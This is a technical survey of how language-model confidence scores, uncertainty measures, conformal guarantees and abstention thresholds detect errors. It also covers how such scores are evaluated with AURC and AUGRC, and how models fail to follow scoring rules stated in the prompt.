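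In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change from one sample to the next. The method was not meant to catch a wrong answer that stays the same, such as 1861 in all ten samples. Such repeated errors are common on hard questions, so a builder can't ignore them.

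Ding analysed 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the same set of graduate-level science questions. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than its smaller sibling, GPT-4.1 mini, but its samples agreed more often. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, and some of the agreement was on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on a smaller set of questions, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of them. A small follow-up with Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model that reasons before answering, still found errors in 36% of high-agreement cases.

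Missing knowledge can cause this kind of error directly. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions whose answers depend on the meaning of a term, without supplying the definition. Disagreement among ten samples, the entropy of their votes, and stated confidence each detected errors with an AUROC of about 0.62. For common words with a new, local meaning, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for the first two and to 0.46 for stated confidence, slightly worse than guessing. This is probably because the model has learned the ordinary meaning well and applies it every time. Domains with little training data probably contain many such words. For example, a small country's statutes may give an everyday term a meaning that appears almost nowhere else on the web.

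Repeated errors limit how far an entropy threshold can lower selective risk. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions have zero entropy and that the model gets 9 of those wrong. The strictest useful threshold accepts all 60, with a selective risk of 15%. A builder who wants 5% can't get it, because all 60 questions have the same entropy and no threshold can separate them.

Phillips and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions (MedicalQA), taking ten samples per question. The problem was clearest in Qwen on TriviaQA, where many answers, right and wrong, had almost zero entropy. The probe gave those answers a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. On TriviaQA, the probe was better than semantic entropy for Qwen (an AUROC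 of 0.89 against 0.84), equal to it for Gemma, and worse for Llama and Ministral.

Because the entropy and the probe's estimate were only moderately correlated, the team combined them in a second logistic regression that returns one risk score. For Ministral on BioASQ, the entropy-based scores could get selective risk down to 15% only by answering very few questions. Adding the probe lowered the minimum risk that could be reached without answering so few.

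To see whether a builder could rely on a chosen error rate, the team set target rates from 5% to 30%, used 150 questions to choose a threshold for each target, and measured the error rate on 150 other questions. The table shows the average gap between the target and measured rates, in percentage points.

| Model | TriviaQA, entropy alone | TriviaQA, combined | BioASQ, entropy alone | BioASQ, combined |
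|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.5 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 6.1 |

This result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy-based scores. It does greatly improve on log-probability for three of the four models on TriviaQA, but it came closer to the target than semantic entropy alone in only four of these eight cases, and in one of four on MedicalQA, where the models answered less than a quarter of the questions correctly. The figures are also noisy. Gemma's 21.5-point gap, the source of the largest improvement, has a standard deviation of 15 points.

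On TriviaQA, the combined score ranked Qwen's answers better (the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.91) but missed the target error rate by more. Better ranking doesn't guarantee a well-placed threshold, particularly when the builder has only 150 questions to set it with.

### Asking a second model

One approach is to use a probe to look for signs of the error inside the model that made it. Another is to have a different model check the answer, since it may not make the same mistake.

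Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising the first model's answer is to a second one:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log q(token t | x, earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and q is the second model's probability for each of them. If the first model consistently answers 1861 and the second gives that year a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 50. If the second model also favors the wrong year and gives it a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25 and the error goes undetected. The second model only reads the answer, so this takes a single pass and far less compute than generating ten new samples.

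With seven small models in various pairings, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. But the first model's entropy was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75, on TriviaQA questions that the models had to answer from memory, which was the test most like questions from a sparse domain. Gorbett and Jana also found that on trivia, unlike on MMLU, the method worked better when the second model was much more accurate than the first, presumably because the second model must contain information that the first lacks.

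Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare full answers instead. They compute

own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a set of models

and treat the difference between the two as a measure of what the model doesn't know. For the ten samples that say 1861, own disagreement is zero. If the other models all give other years, total disagreement is 1 (counting two answers as similar only if they give the same year), so the difference is 1 as well.

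The team kept the total at ten answers by taking two from each of five models rather than ten from one. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the different models disagreed clearly more on the wrong answers than on the right ones. Using total disagreement as the score raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Accuracy improved less, rising at 80% coverage from 66% to 69% on HotpotQA and from 69% to 70% on TriviaQA.

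All this relies on the models making different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree on wrong answers more often than they would by chance, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that choosing a checker from another family reduced the correlation between two models' errors but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

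Models that share a gap in their training data could guess differently, which would raise a flag, or settle on the same plausible answer, which would not. The best evidence from a specialised domain suggests that they tend to settle on the same answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98% of questions, at least one model was right, so a panel of 15 would nearly always include a dissenter when most models were wrong. But a single checker could easily share the error, and treating every dissent as a warning would also flag many correct answers.

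### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the task. For example, "When did the king die?" has many valid answers, and further training would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mainly on English, which may have high epistemic uncertainty in a low-resource language until its developers add text in that language.

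Only epistemic uncertainty should therefore track sparse data. A question about an unnamed king is just as ambiguous in English as in Maltese, so a score that responds to ambiguity will cause abstentions in domains with plenty of text. But even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would be an imperfect flag for sparse data. Kang and colleagues also attribute epistemic uncertainty to poor model design, and Calderon and colleagues found that recent models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

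The standard way to separate the two kinds imagines many versions of a model that all fit the training data, and compares their predictions:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each version's prediction + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the spread that remains within each version. The mutual information is the epistemic part, and measures how much the versions differ. Take just two versions:

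| Question | Each version's prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | both say 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| When was Dun Karm born? | one is sure of 1861, the other of 1871 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| What is the birthday of someone absent from the corpus? | both spread evenly over 365 dates | 5.90 | 5.90 | 0 |

The birthday question is a problem for this scheme. The model lacks the fact, but because both versions give the same even spread of answers, the formula counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) would call that spread epistemic, because it comes from not knowing the answer. Hamidieh and colleagues treat any variation among a single model's answers as aleatoric. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) drops the two-way split and separates ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in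 the choice of tokens.

Epistemic uncertainty is also hard to measure in practice, because nobody retrains a large model many times to see how its versions differ. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), no tractable method can estimate the mutual information for models of this size, so researchers have to approximate epistemic uncertainty in other ways.

No confidence score in common use isolates gaps in a model's knowledge. Maximum class probability and log-probability fall when a model lacks the answer, but also when several answers are valid, and log-probability also falls when one answer has many wordings. Semantic entropy corrects for wording but not for ambiguity, so it is as high when an ambiguous question yields ten different kings as when the model makes ten different guesses at an unknown date. P(True), stated confidence and probes estimate whether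 an answer is correct, but don't distinguish between reasons it might be wrong. All of these scores can miss a knowledge gap if the model answers confidently anyway, which *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists as a typical result of asking about niche subjects or recent events.

Cross-model disagreement comes closest, because it compares models that differ in their training, but it also rises when there are many valid answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found that it worked poorly on summarisation, where good summaries differ, and best on tasks where correct answers look alike. Their epistemic term alone was also a worse error filter than the model's own consistency, with accuracy of 62% compared with 69% on TriviaQA at 80% coverage.

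Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested more directly whether disagreement between models reflects missing knowledge. If it does, each model should tend to get questions that depend on the same knowledge all right or all wrong. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right under every rotation of the answer options, the remaining pattern was barely significant, and Ali traced it to two pairs of near-identical models and to Llama-3.2-1B.

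## Setting the threshold

A confidence score ranks answers, but the builder still has to choose the score below which the model abstains. Three common ways to choose it are to set a penalty for abstaining, fix the share of questions the model answers, or fix the maximum error rate.

### Cost, coverage or risk

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, then

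expected cost of answering = 1 − p

cost of abstaining = c

Under Chow's rule, the system answers when 1 − p < c, or equivalently when p > 1 − c, because answering then has a lower expected loss than abstaining. With c = 0.2, the system should answer when the probability of being right exceeds 0.8. An answer with p = 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1, half the loss from abstaining, while an answer with p = 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3. At exactly 0.8, both choices have the same expected loss. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so a bank that loses €25 on each wrong answer and pays €5 for a clerk to take over a question also has c = 0.2.

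*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* expresses the same rule as a point system, which a developer can also state in the model's prompt. A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ, and an abstention scores zero, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p > τ. Setting τ to 0.8 is the same as setting c to 0.2.

Chow's rule needs real probabilities, not just a good ranking. If answers with a score of 0.85 are right only 60% of the time, their average penalty is 0.4, twice the penalty for abstaining. The builder therefore has to calibrate the score first, and the calibration may not hold on other data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* calibrated two scores for Qwen3-14B on 500 TriviaQA questions and applied them unchanged to NQ-Open, where both systems did worse than one that always abstains.

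Setting the threshold by coverage requires no labelled answers. If a helpdesk's staff can handle a fifth of its questions, the builder sorts recent questions by score and sets the threshold so that a fifth fall below it. This method does not limit errors. If the questions become harder and the builder resets the threshold to keep coverage at 80%, the system will give more wrong answers.

Setting the threshold by risk means answering as many questions as possible while keeping selective risk below a target. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule has the same form in all three cases. However, the highest chance of error it accepts depends on what the builder fixes.

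| The builder fixes | The best rule achieves | Highest chance of error it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| a cost c for abstaining | the lowest average cost | c |
| a minimum coverage | the lowest selective risk | the level that just gives that coverage |
| a maximum selective risk | the highest coverage | the level at which the average over all answers reaches the maximum |

A system with a risk target may accept answers that are individually much riskier than the target. Suppose 90% of questions have a 4% chance of error and 10% have a 14% chance. The average is 5%, so under a 5% target the best rule is to answer everything, including the questions with a 14% chance of error. If those questions come from a sparse domain, the lower error rate on the easier questions offsets the higher rate there, and the system never abstains in that domain.

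The rule must also handle ties. If 60 of 100 questions share the best possible score and the builder wants 50% coverage, the system has to answer each of the 60 with probability 5/6. That gives the target coverage but doesn't lower selective risk.

### Guaranteeing an error rate from a labelled sample

Builders don't know the true chance of error and have to estimate it from labelled questions. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold at which the sample's error rate meets the target. But the sample's error rate can be low at some thresholds by luck, and this method tends to select those thresholds. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that heuristic thresholds missed the target error rate in 7.5–12.5% of settings.

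*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives an algorithm that accounts for the chance that a sample is unrepresentative. The builder chooses a target error rate and an acceptable probability δ that the true error rate will exceed it, then collects m labelled questions drawn independently from the population the system will serve.

1. Sort the m questions by confidence score.
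2. Use the score of the middle question as a trial threshold. Count the n answers at or above it, and the k wrong ones among them.
3. Find the error rate b that solves Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, where the sum runs from j = 0 to k and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, and otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, and stop after log₂ m steps, rounded up.

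The sum in step 3 is a binomial tail, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer in n answers if the true error rate were b. A true rate higher than b would make so few errors even less likely, which is why b serves as an upper bound. The algorithm tries several thresholds and the bound could fail at any of them, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps to get δ′.

The bound is easiest to see when the sample contains no errors. The sum then has a single term, and the equation becomes

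(1 − b)ⁿ = δ′

To certify an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence at a single threshold chosen in advance, the builder needs n accepted answers, all correct, where 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The smallest such n is 59. With one error among the accepted answers, the requirement rises to 93, with two to 124, and with three to 153. Searching for the threshold also raises the requirement. With 1,000 labelled questions, the algorithm takes ten steps, so δ′ is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and the number of error-free answers needed rises from 59 to 104.

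Only accepted answers count towards these numbers. Suppose 1% of a system's questions come from a sparse domain and the system answers 30% of those. A builder who labels questions at random would have to label almost 20,000 to get 59 accepted answers from that domain.

For a large and uniform population, the algorithm can work well. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on an image classifier with an error rate of about 6.5%, using roughly 5,000 labelled pictures to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target risk of 1% and δ = 0.001, the classifier labelled 79% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. Researchers still use the algorithm. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra and compares scores by how much coverage each allows at the same target risk.

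Halving the search range makes sense only if selective risk falls steadily as the threshold rises, which it does not always do. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the search may therefore fail to find a threshold that meets the target. The bound that the algorithm returns is still valid but may be above the target, so the builder has to check it before using the threshold. Kotte avoids the problem by starting with the strictest threshold and lowering it until a test fails. Because the scan stops at the first failure, it can use the full δ at each step, but a few errors near the top of the confidence ranking can end it early.

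Some targets are out of reach at any reasonable coverage. Suppose a model would get a share μ of all questions wrong and the target is α, which is lower. The best possible score would reject only wrong answers. Even then, as Kotte shows, the system has to abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. For five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average error rate was 44% on TriviaQA and 80% on NQ-Open. With a 10% target, this gives minimum abstention rates of 38% and 78%.

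The same formula gives the minimum abstention rate that a risk target would require if it applied within each domain. BLOOM-176B had error rates of about 75% on rare TriviaQA questions and 45% on common ones. To keep errors below 10% of its answers in each group, it would have to abstain on at least 72% of the rare questions and 39% of the common ones. A target for the whole population doesn't require the abstention rates to differ in this way.

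### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use labelled calibration data to give guarantees without assuming any particular distribution of questions or scores. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply one to language models. They count a loss of 1 when the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 when it gives a right answer or abstains. With n calibration questions and a target α, they choose the lowest threshold for which

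(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration questions and a 5% target, the system may give up to 49 wrong answers in the calibration set. This limit guarantees that the probability of giving a wrong answer to the next question is at most 5%.

That probability covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so it is not selective risk. If the system answers 20% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, a quarter of its answers are wrong. A system that always abstains also meets the guarantee, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes.

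The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. A 5% average alone implies only that the chance of a true error rate of 50% or more is at most 10%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive a stronger bound for independent samples. With 1,000 calibration questions and the same 5% target, the true rate is at most 8.8% with 95% confidence.

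The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the future question is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The argument in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) has three steps.

1. Put the n calibration questions and the future question in one pool. Let t be the lowest threshold at which the system would give wrong answers to at most a share α of the pool. The builder can't compute t, because the future question has no label yet.
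2. The builder's own threshold is at least as high as t, because the "+ 1" in the formula already counts the future question as a wrong answer. Raising a threshold never adds a wrong answer, so the future question is no more likely to get one under the builder's threshold than under t.
3. The value of t depends on which questions are in the pool, but not on their order. By exchangeability, the future question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 questions. Its chance of getting a wrong answer under t is therefore the pool's average, which is at most α.

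Step 3 fails if the future question comes from a different mix than the calibration questions. For example, if the calibration questions are mostly in English and the next thousand users write in Maltese, the next question is not equally likely to be any member of the pool.

Step 2 fails for selective risk because selective risk can rise when the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk by adding an error term, which is small if removing one calibration question barely moves the threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an error term has to be divided by coverage, so it grows when the system answers few questions. The paper also gives an exact counterexample to an earlier method, which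 takes the most permissive threshold that looks safe on the calibration set. In the counterexample, the method exceeds its target risk even though all the data are independent draws from one population.

Their repair starts from a strict threshold that the builder has shown to be safe on separate data, then loosens it to accept only a limited number of additional calibration answers. Suppose the target is 5%, the strict threshold accepts 40% of questions with a 2% error rate, and there are 1,000 calibration questions. Their simpler formula then lets the system accept at most ten more calibration answers beyond the 400 or so that the strict threshold accepts. This guarantees that selective risk itself meets the target, but only on average over calibration sets and future questions.

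Experiments confirm that these guarantees are fragile when the population changes. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in cases where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer missed it just as often, at every step size tested. A monitor that was shown the correct answer to every question, including those on which the system abstained, approved none of the 16 transfers. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the exchangeability assumption and instead learns continually from partial feedback, which may be adversarial. But such methods need feedback, and they get little of it in domains that few users ask about.

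Smaller changes can also break a guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a standard conformal threshold exceeded its risk budget in up to 47% of trials after a moderate shift in the mix of question groups.

Even with no shift, a guarantee on the average error rate does not limit errors in a small domain. Suppose 2% of questions are in Maltese and the system answers all of them incorrectly. Those errors add 2 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the system also answers 3% of the other questions incorrectly, the overall rate is 4.9%, which is within a 5% guarantee. The same arithmetic applies to the algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv, whose bound covers all accepted answers together.

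A guarantee for every individual question would solve this, but it is impossible without further assumptions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show this in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one. A method that had to be valid for every input under any distribution would have to return uselessly large sets. Builders can get a guarantee for domains they name in advance if they set a separate threshold for each domain and have enough labelled questions from each.

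### Comparing systems over all thresholds

Researchers who develop confidence scores usually want to compare them without choosing a threshold. They most often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For N answers sorted from most to least confident, the AURC is the average of the error rates among the top 1, the top 2, and so on up to N.

This average weights confident errors heavily, because an error near the top of the ranking counts in almost every term and makes up a large share of the early ones. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) shows that a system can therefore get a better AURC than one that is more accurate and ranks its answers better.

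One proposed replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each coverage level, it divides the number of wrong answers given by all N questions rather than by the number of questions answered. Conformal abstention limits this same quantity. With this change, an error on the answer ranked most confident counts only twice as much as an error on one ranked in the middle.

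The ten answers from the beginning of the report, with errors in places 3, 8, 9 and 10, illustrate the difference. System B is a hypothetical system with the same accuracy.

| System | Places of the four errors | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 8, 9, 10 | 0.83 | 0.208 | 0.12 |
| B | 5, 6, 8, 10 | 0.79 | 0.193 | 0.13 |

System B ranks more wrong answers above right ones and scores worse on both AUROC and AUGRC. It scores better on AURC because its first error comes later. An AUGRC of 0.12 means that, averaged over all levels of coverage, 12% of questions get a wrong answer.

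Traub and colleagues also find faults in the other common measures. AUROC does not account for the model's accuracy. Excess AURC, which is AURC minus the area that a perfect ranking would achieve, keeps AURC's heavy weight on confident errors. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, mixes calibration with ranking and works only for scores that are probabilities.

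The choice of measure affects published rankings. When the team compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one case, AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and ranked its predictions less well by confidence, mainly because a handful of the other method's 446 errors had high confidence. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Faulty answer keys in question sets could distort AURC in the same way.

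AURC has remained in use, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still describes it as a popular summary. Later work has also found limits to AUGRC. For right-or-wrong answers,

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the model's accuracy. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that if two scores rank the same model's answers, a is the same for both, so AUGRC and AUROC must put them in the same order. A researcher who reports both hasn't checked the result twice. AUGRC adds information only when accuracy differs, for example between two models.

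In small samples, it matters how the area is calculated. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compares two methods, one that draws straight lines between points and one that uses the value at the end of each interval. For system A, these give 0.12 and 0.14. The gap depends on the number of errors, so the choice of method can change which of two models looks better. Ties cause a similar problem, because sorting software may put tied answers in an arbitrary order. Both *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* and *ShiftGuard* (2026), which uses AURC, average over all possible orders. Ties are common with scores such as semantic entropy, which often gives many answers exactly zero.

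These summaries usually treat every error as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical AURC and excess AURC even though one makes much more serious mistakes, and that AURC can give the better score to the system with lower utility. The argument applies to any measure that depends only on where the errors fall in the ranking, including AUGRC when it counts answers only as right or wrong. Traub and colleagues allow other error functions in AUGRC, so a researcher who knows how serious each error is can weight the errors accordingly.

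A whole-curve measure can also favour the wrong system for a particular use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that does best at 50–70% coverage, which gives it a good area under the curve, but does worse than its rivals at 80%. A builder who needs 80% coverage should compare selective risk at that point. If the builder knows only the range of coverage needed, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over that range alone.

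## Letting the model abstain, or applying the threshold outside it

In the systems described so far, the model answers every question and a separate rule withholds low-scoring answers. A developer can instead train the model to abstain, or specify in the prompt when it should. There may then be no separate score or threshold to adjust.

### Learning to reject

In 2019, Geifman and El-Yaniv built SelectiveNet, an image classifier that learns what to reject while it learns to classify. The network has three outputs. One labels the picture, and another gives a number between 0 and 1 that decides whether to show the label. The developer chooses a target coverage c, and training minimises

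selective risk + 32 × max(0, c − coverage)²

The second term is zero when the network answers enough pictures and grows quickly when it doesn't. The third output, used only in training, labels every picture and contributes half of the total loss. Without it, the network would focus on some of the training pictures before it had learned good features from all of them.

At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, SelectiveNet mislabelled 0.86% of the pictures it answered, compared with 1.05% for a standard network with a threshold on maximum class probability. The gain was larger on pictures of cats and dogs (0.35% against 0.68%), but there was no gain on house numbers at 95% coverage. SelectiveNet still needed an outside threshold to reach the coverage the developer wanted. When trained for 70% coverage, it answered 77% of the test pictures, so Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the threshold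 using unlabelled pictures.

SelectiveNet's lower error rate may come from a stronger classifier rather than better choices about what to reject. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that this can happen with learned rejection, according to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. The same problem arises with language models, because training a model to abstain also changes its answers.

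### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Benchmarks that report only accuracy give no credit for abstaining, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

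The paper's lower bound for facts that appear once applies to models immediately after pretraining. To improve the later stages, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t, and a wrong answer earns 0. Under this scoring, a model should answer when its probability of being right, p, exceeds t, which is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t.

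The reward for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty for errors. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t changes the scale but not the best decision:

| Outcome | Score in the prompt | After subtracting t | After dividing by 1 − t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − t | 1 |
| Abstention | t | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −t | −t/(1 − t) |

The penalty for an error is therefore t/(1 − t) times the credit for a right answer, which is 1 times at t = 0.5, 3 times at t = 0.75 and 9 times at t = 0.9. Some benchmarks already penalise errors. AA-Omniscience does so and also rewards abstention, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. But if evaluators apply the penalty only when they score the answers, the model can't use it to adjust how cautiously it answers.

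Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA with open rubrics. All four abstained more as t rose, but not enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, quotes the models' scores on the penalty scale, where abstaining on every question scores 0.

| Model | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
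| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All eight scores are negative, so each model would have scored higher by never answering. For comparison, a model that answered half the questions and got 70% of those right would score −1 at t = 0.9.

The experiment mainly tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. The model answers twice and judges whether the two answers are consistent, and the system abstains if they are not. Under ordinary scoring, the technique reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would reject it. With the rule in the prompt, the technique raised every model's score at every penalty. At t = 0, where abstaining earns nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The technique resembles an outside rule because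 it can withhold an answer that the model has already given. Its success suggests that a separate check can improve on even these models' own decisions.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model may abstain more when the prompt contains a scoring rule without actually applying the rule. Moon lists three requirements for following a stated threshold profitably:

1. Abstaining is an available reply.
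2. The model compares a probability of being right with the threshold.
3. The model has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it.

Telling a model that it may reply "I abstain" addresses only the first requirement. To separate the three requirements, Moon tested 12 checkpoints from three successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Each received 500 factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule, with and without an extra line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Moon also tested eight other open models, including the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The table shows how often they abstained.

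| Models and prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4, without the line | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4, with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered mean abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it. A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but four of the other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line, and their rates still rose by at most 3.4 points.

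These abstentions would be a poor flag for domains with little training data, because abstaining at random at the same rate would also give a flag recall of 91%.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model whose estimate of its chance of being right doesn't depend on t should never abstain at one threshold and answer the same question at a stricter one. Without the extra line, the 12 checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40%. With the line, the average was 2%. A model that gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right could make the decisions seen with the line, but its estimates would be much too low. When Moon calibrated P(True), the model's own check of a proposed answer, 46% of the answers scored above 50%, and 71% of those were right.

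To test the second requirement directly, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt also included the question, the answer and the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A low score alone doesn't prove that a model's thresholds are wrong, because a model that has the right thresholds but responds to them very gradually may score only 0.05. But most of the thresholds were wrong. When t rose by 0.4, the probability at which the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints switched from abstaining to answering rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and in Tulu 3 it fell. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, yet with the extra line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. These two models could make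 some use of a supplied probability, but this made little difference when they had to judge their own answers.

The evidence on the third requirement is unclear. At the same coverage, the checkpoints on average withheld more correct answers than a P(True) threshold would have, but this result varied with the checkpoint and the grading method. It is also difficult to decide what counts as an abstention. In 7.7% of the replies to the rule alone, the main grader marked an abstention although the first sentence didn't declare one.

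Moon also tried to train the behaviour into OLMo 3, using TriviaQA questions and the thresholds 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Both versions were sensitive to prompt wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions they answered at t = 0.75 from 6% or less to about 93%.

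### An outside threshold on unfamiliar questions

Moon compared these decisions with a simple rule applied outside the model. The model answers every question, and each answer gets a P(True) score. Isotonic regression, fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, converts the scores into probabilities using a step function that never falls as the score rises. The system shows an answer only if its probability exceeds t. Raising t therefore can't increase coverage, but the answers shown may still not be worth giving.

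In the first comparison, the calibration labels came from the same set of questions as the test, but no question's own label helped set its probability. The last column gives the points earned per 100 questions beyond what always abstaining would earn, with 1 point for a right answer and t points for an abstention.

| t | Method | Coverage | Right among answers | Points above always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
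| 0.5 | outside threshold | 46% | 71% | +9.2 |
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | +2.5 |
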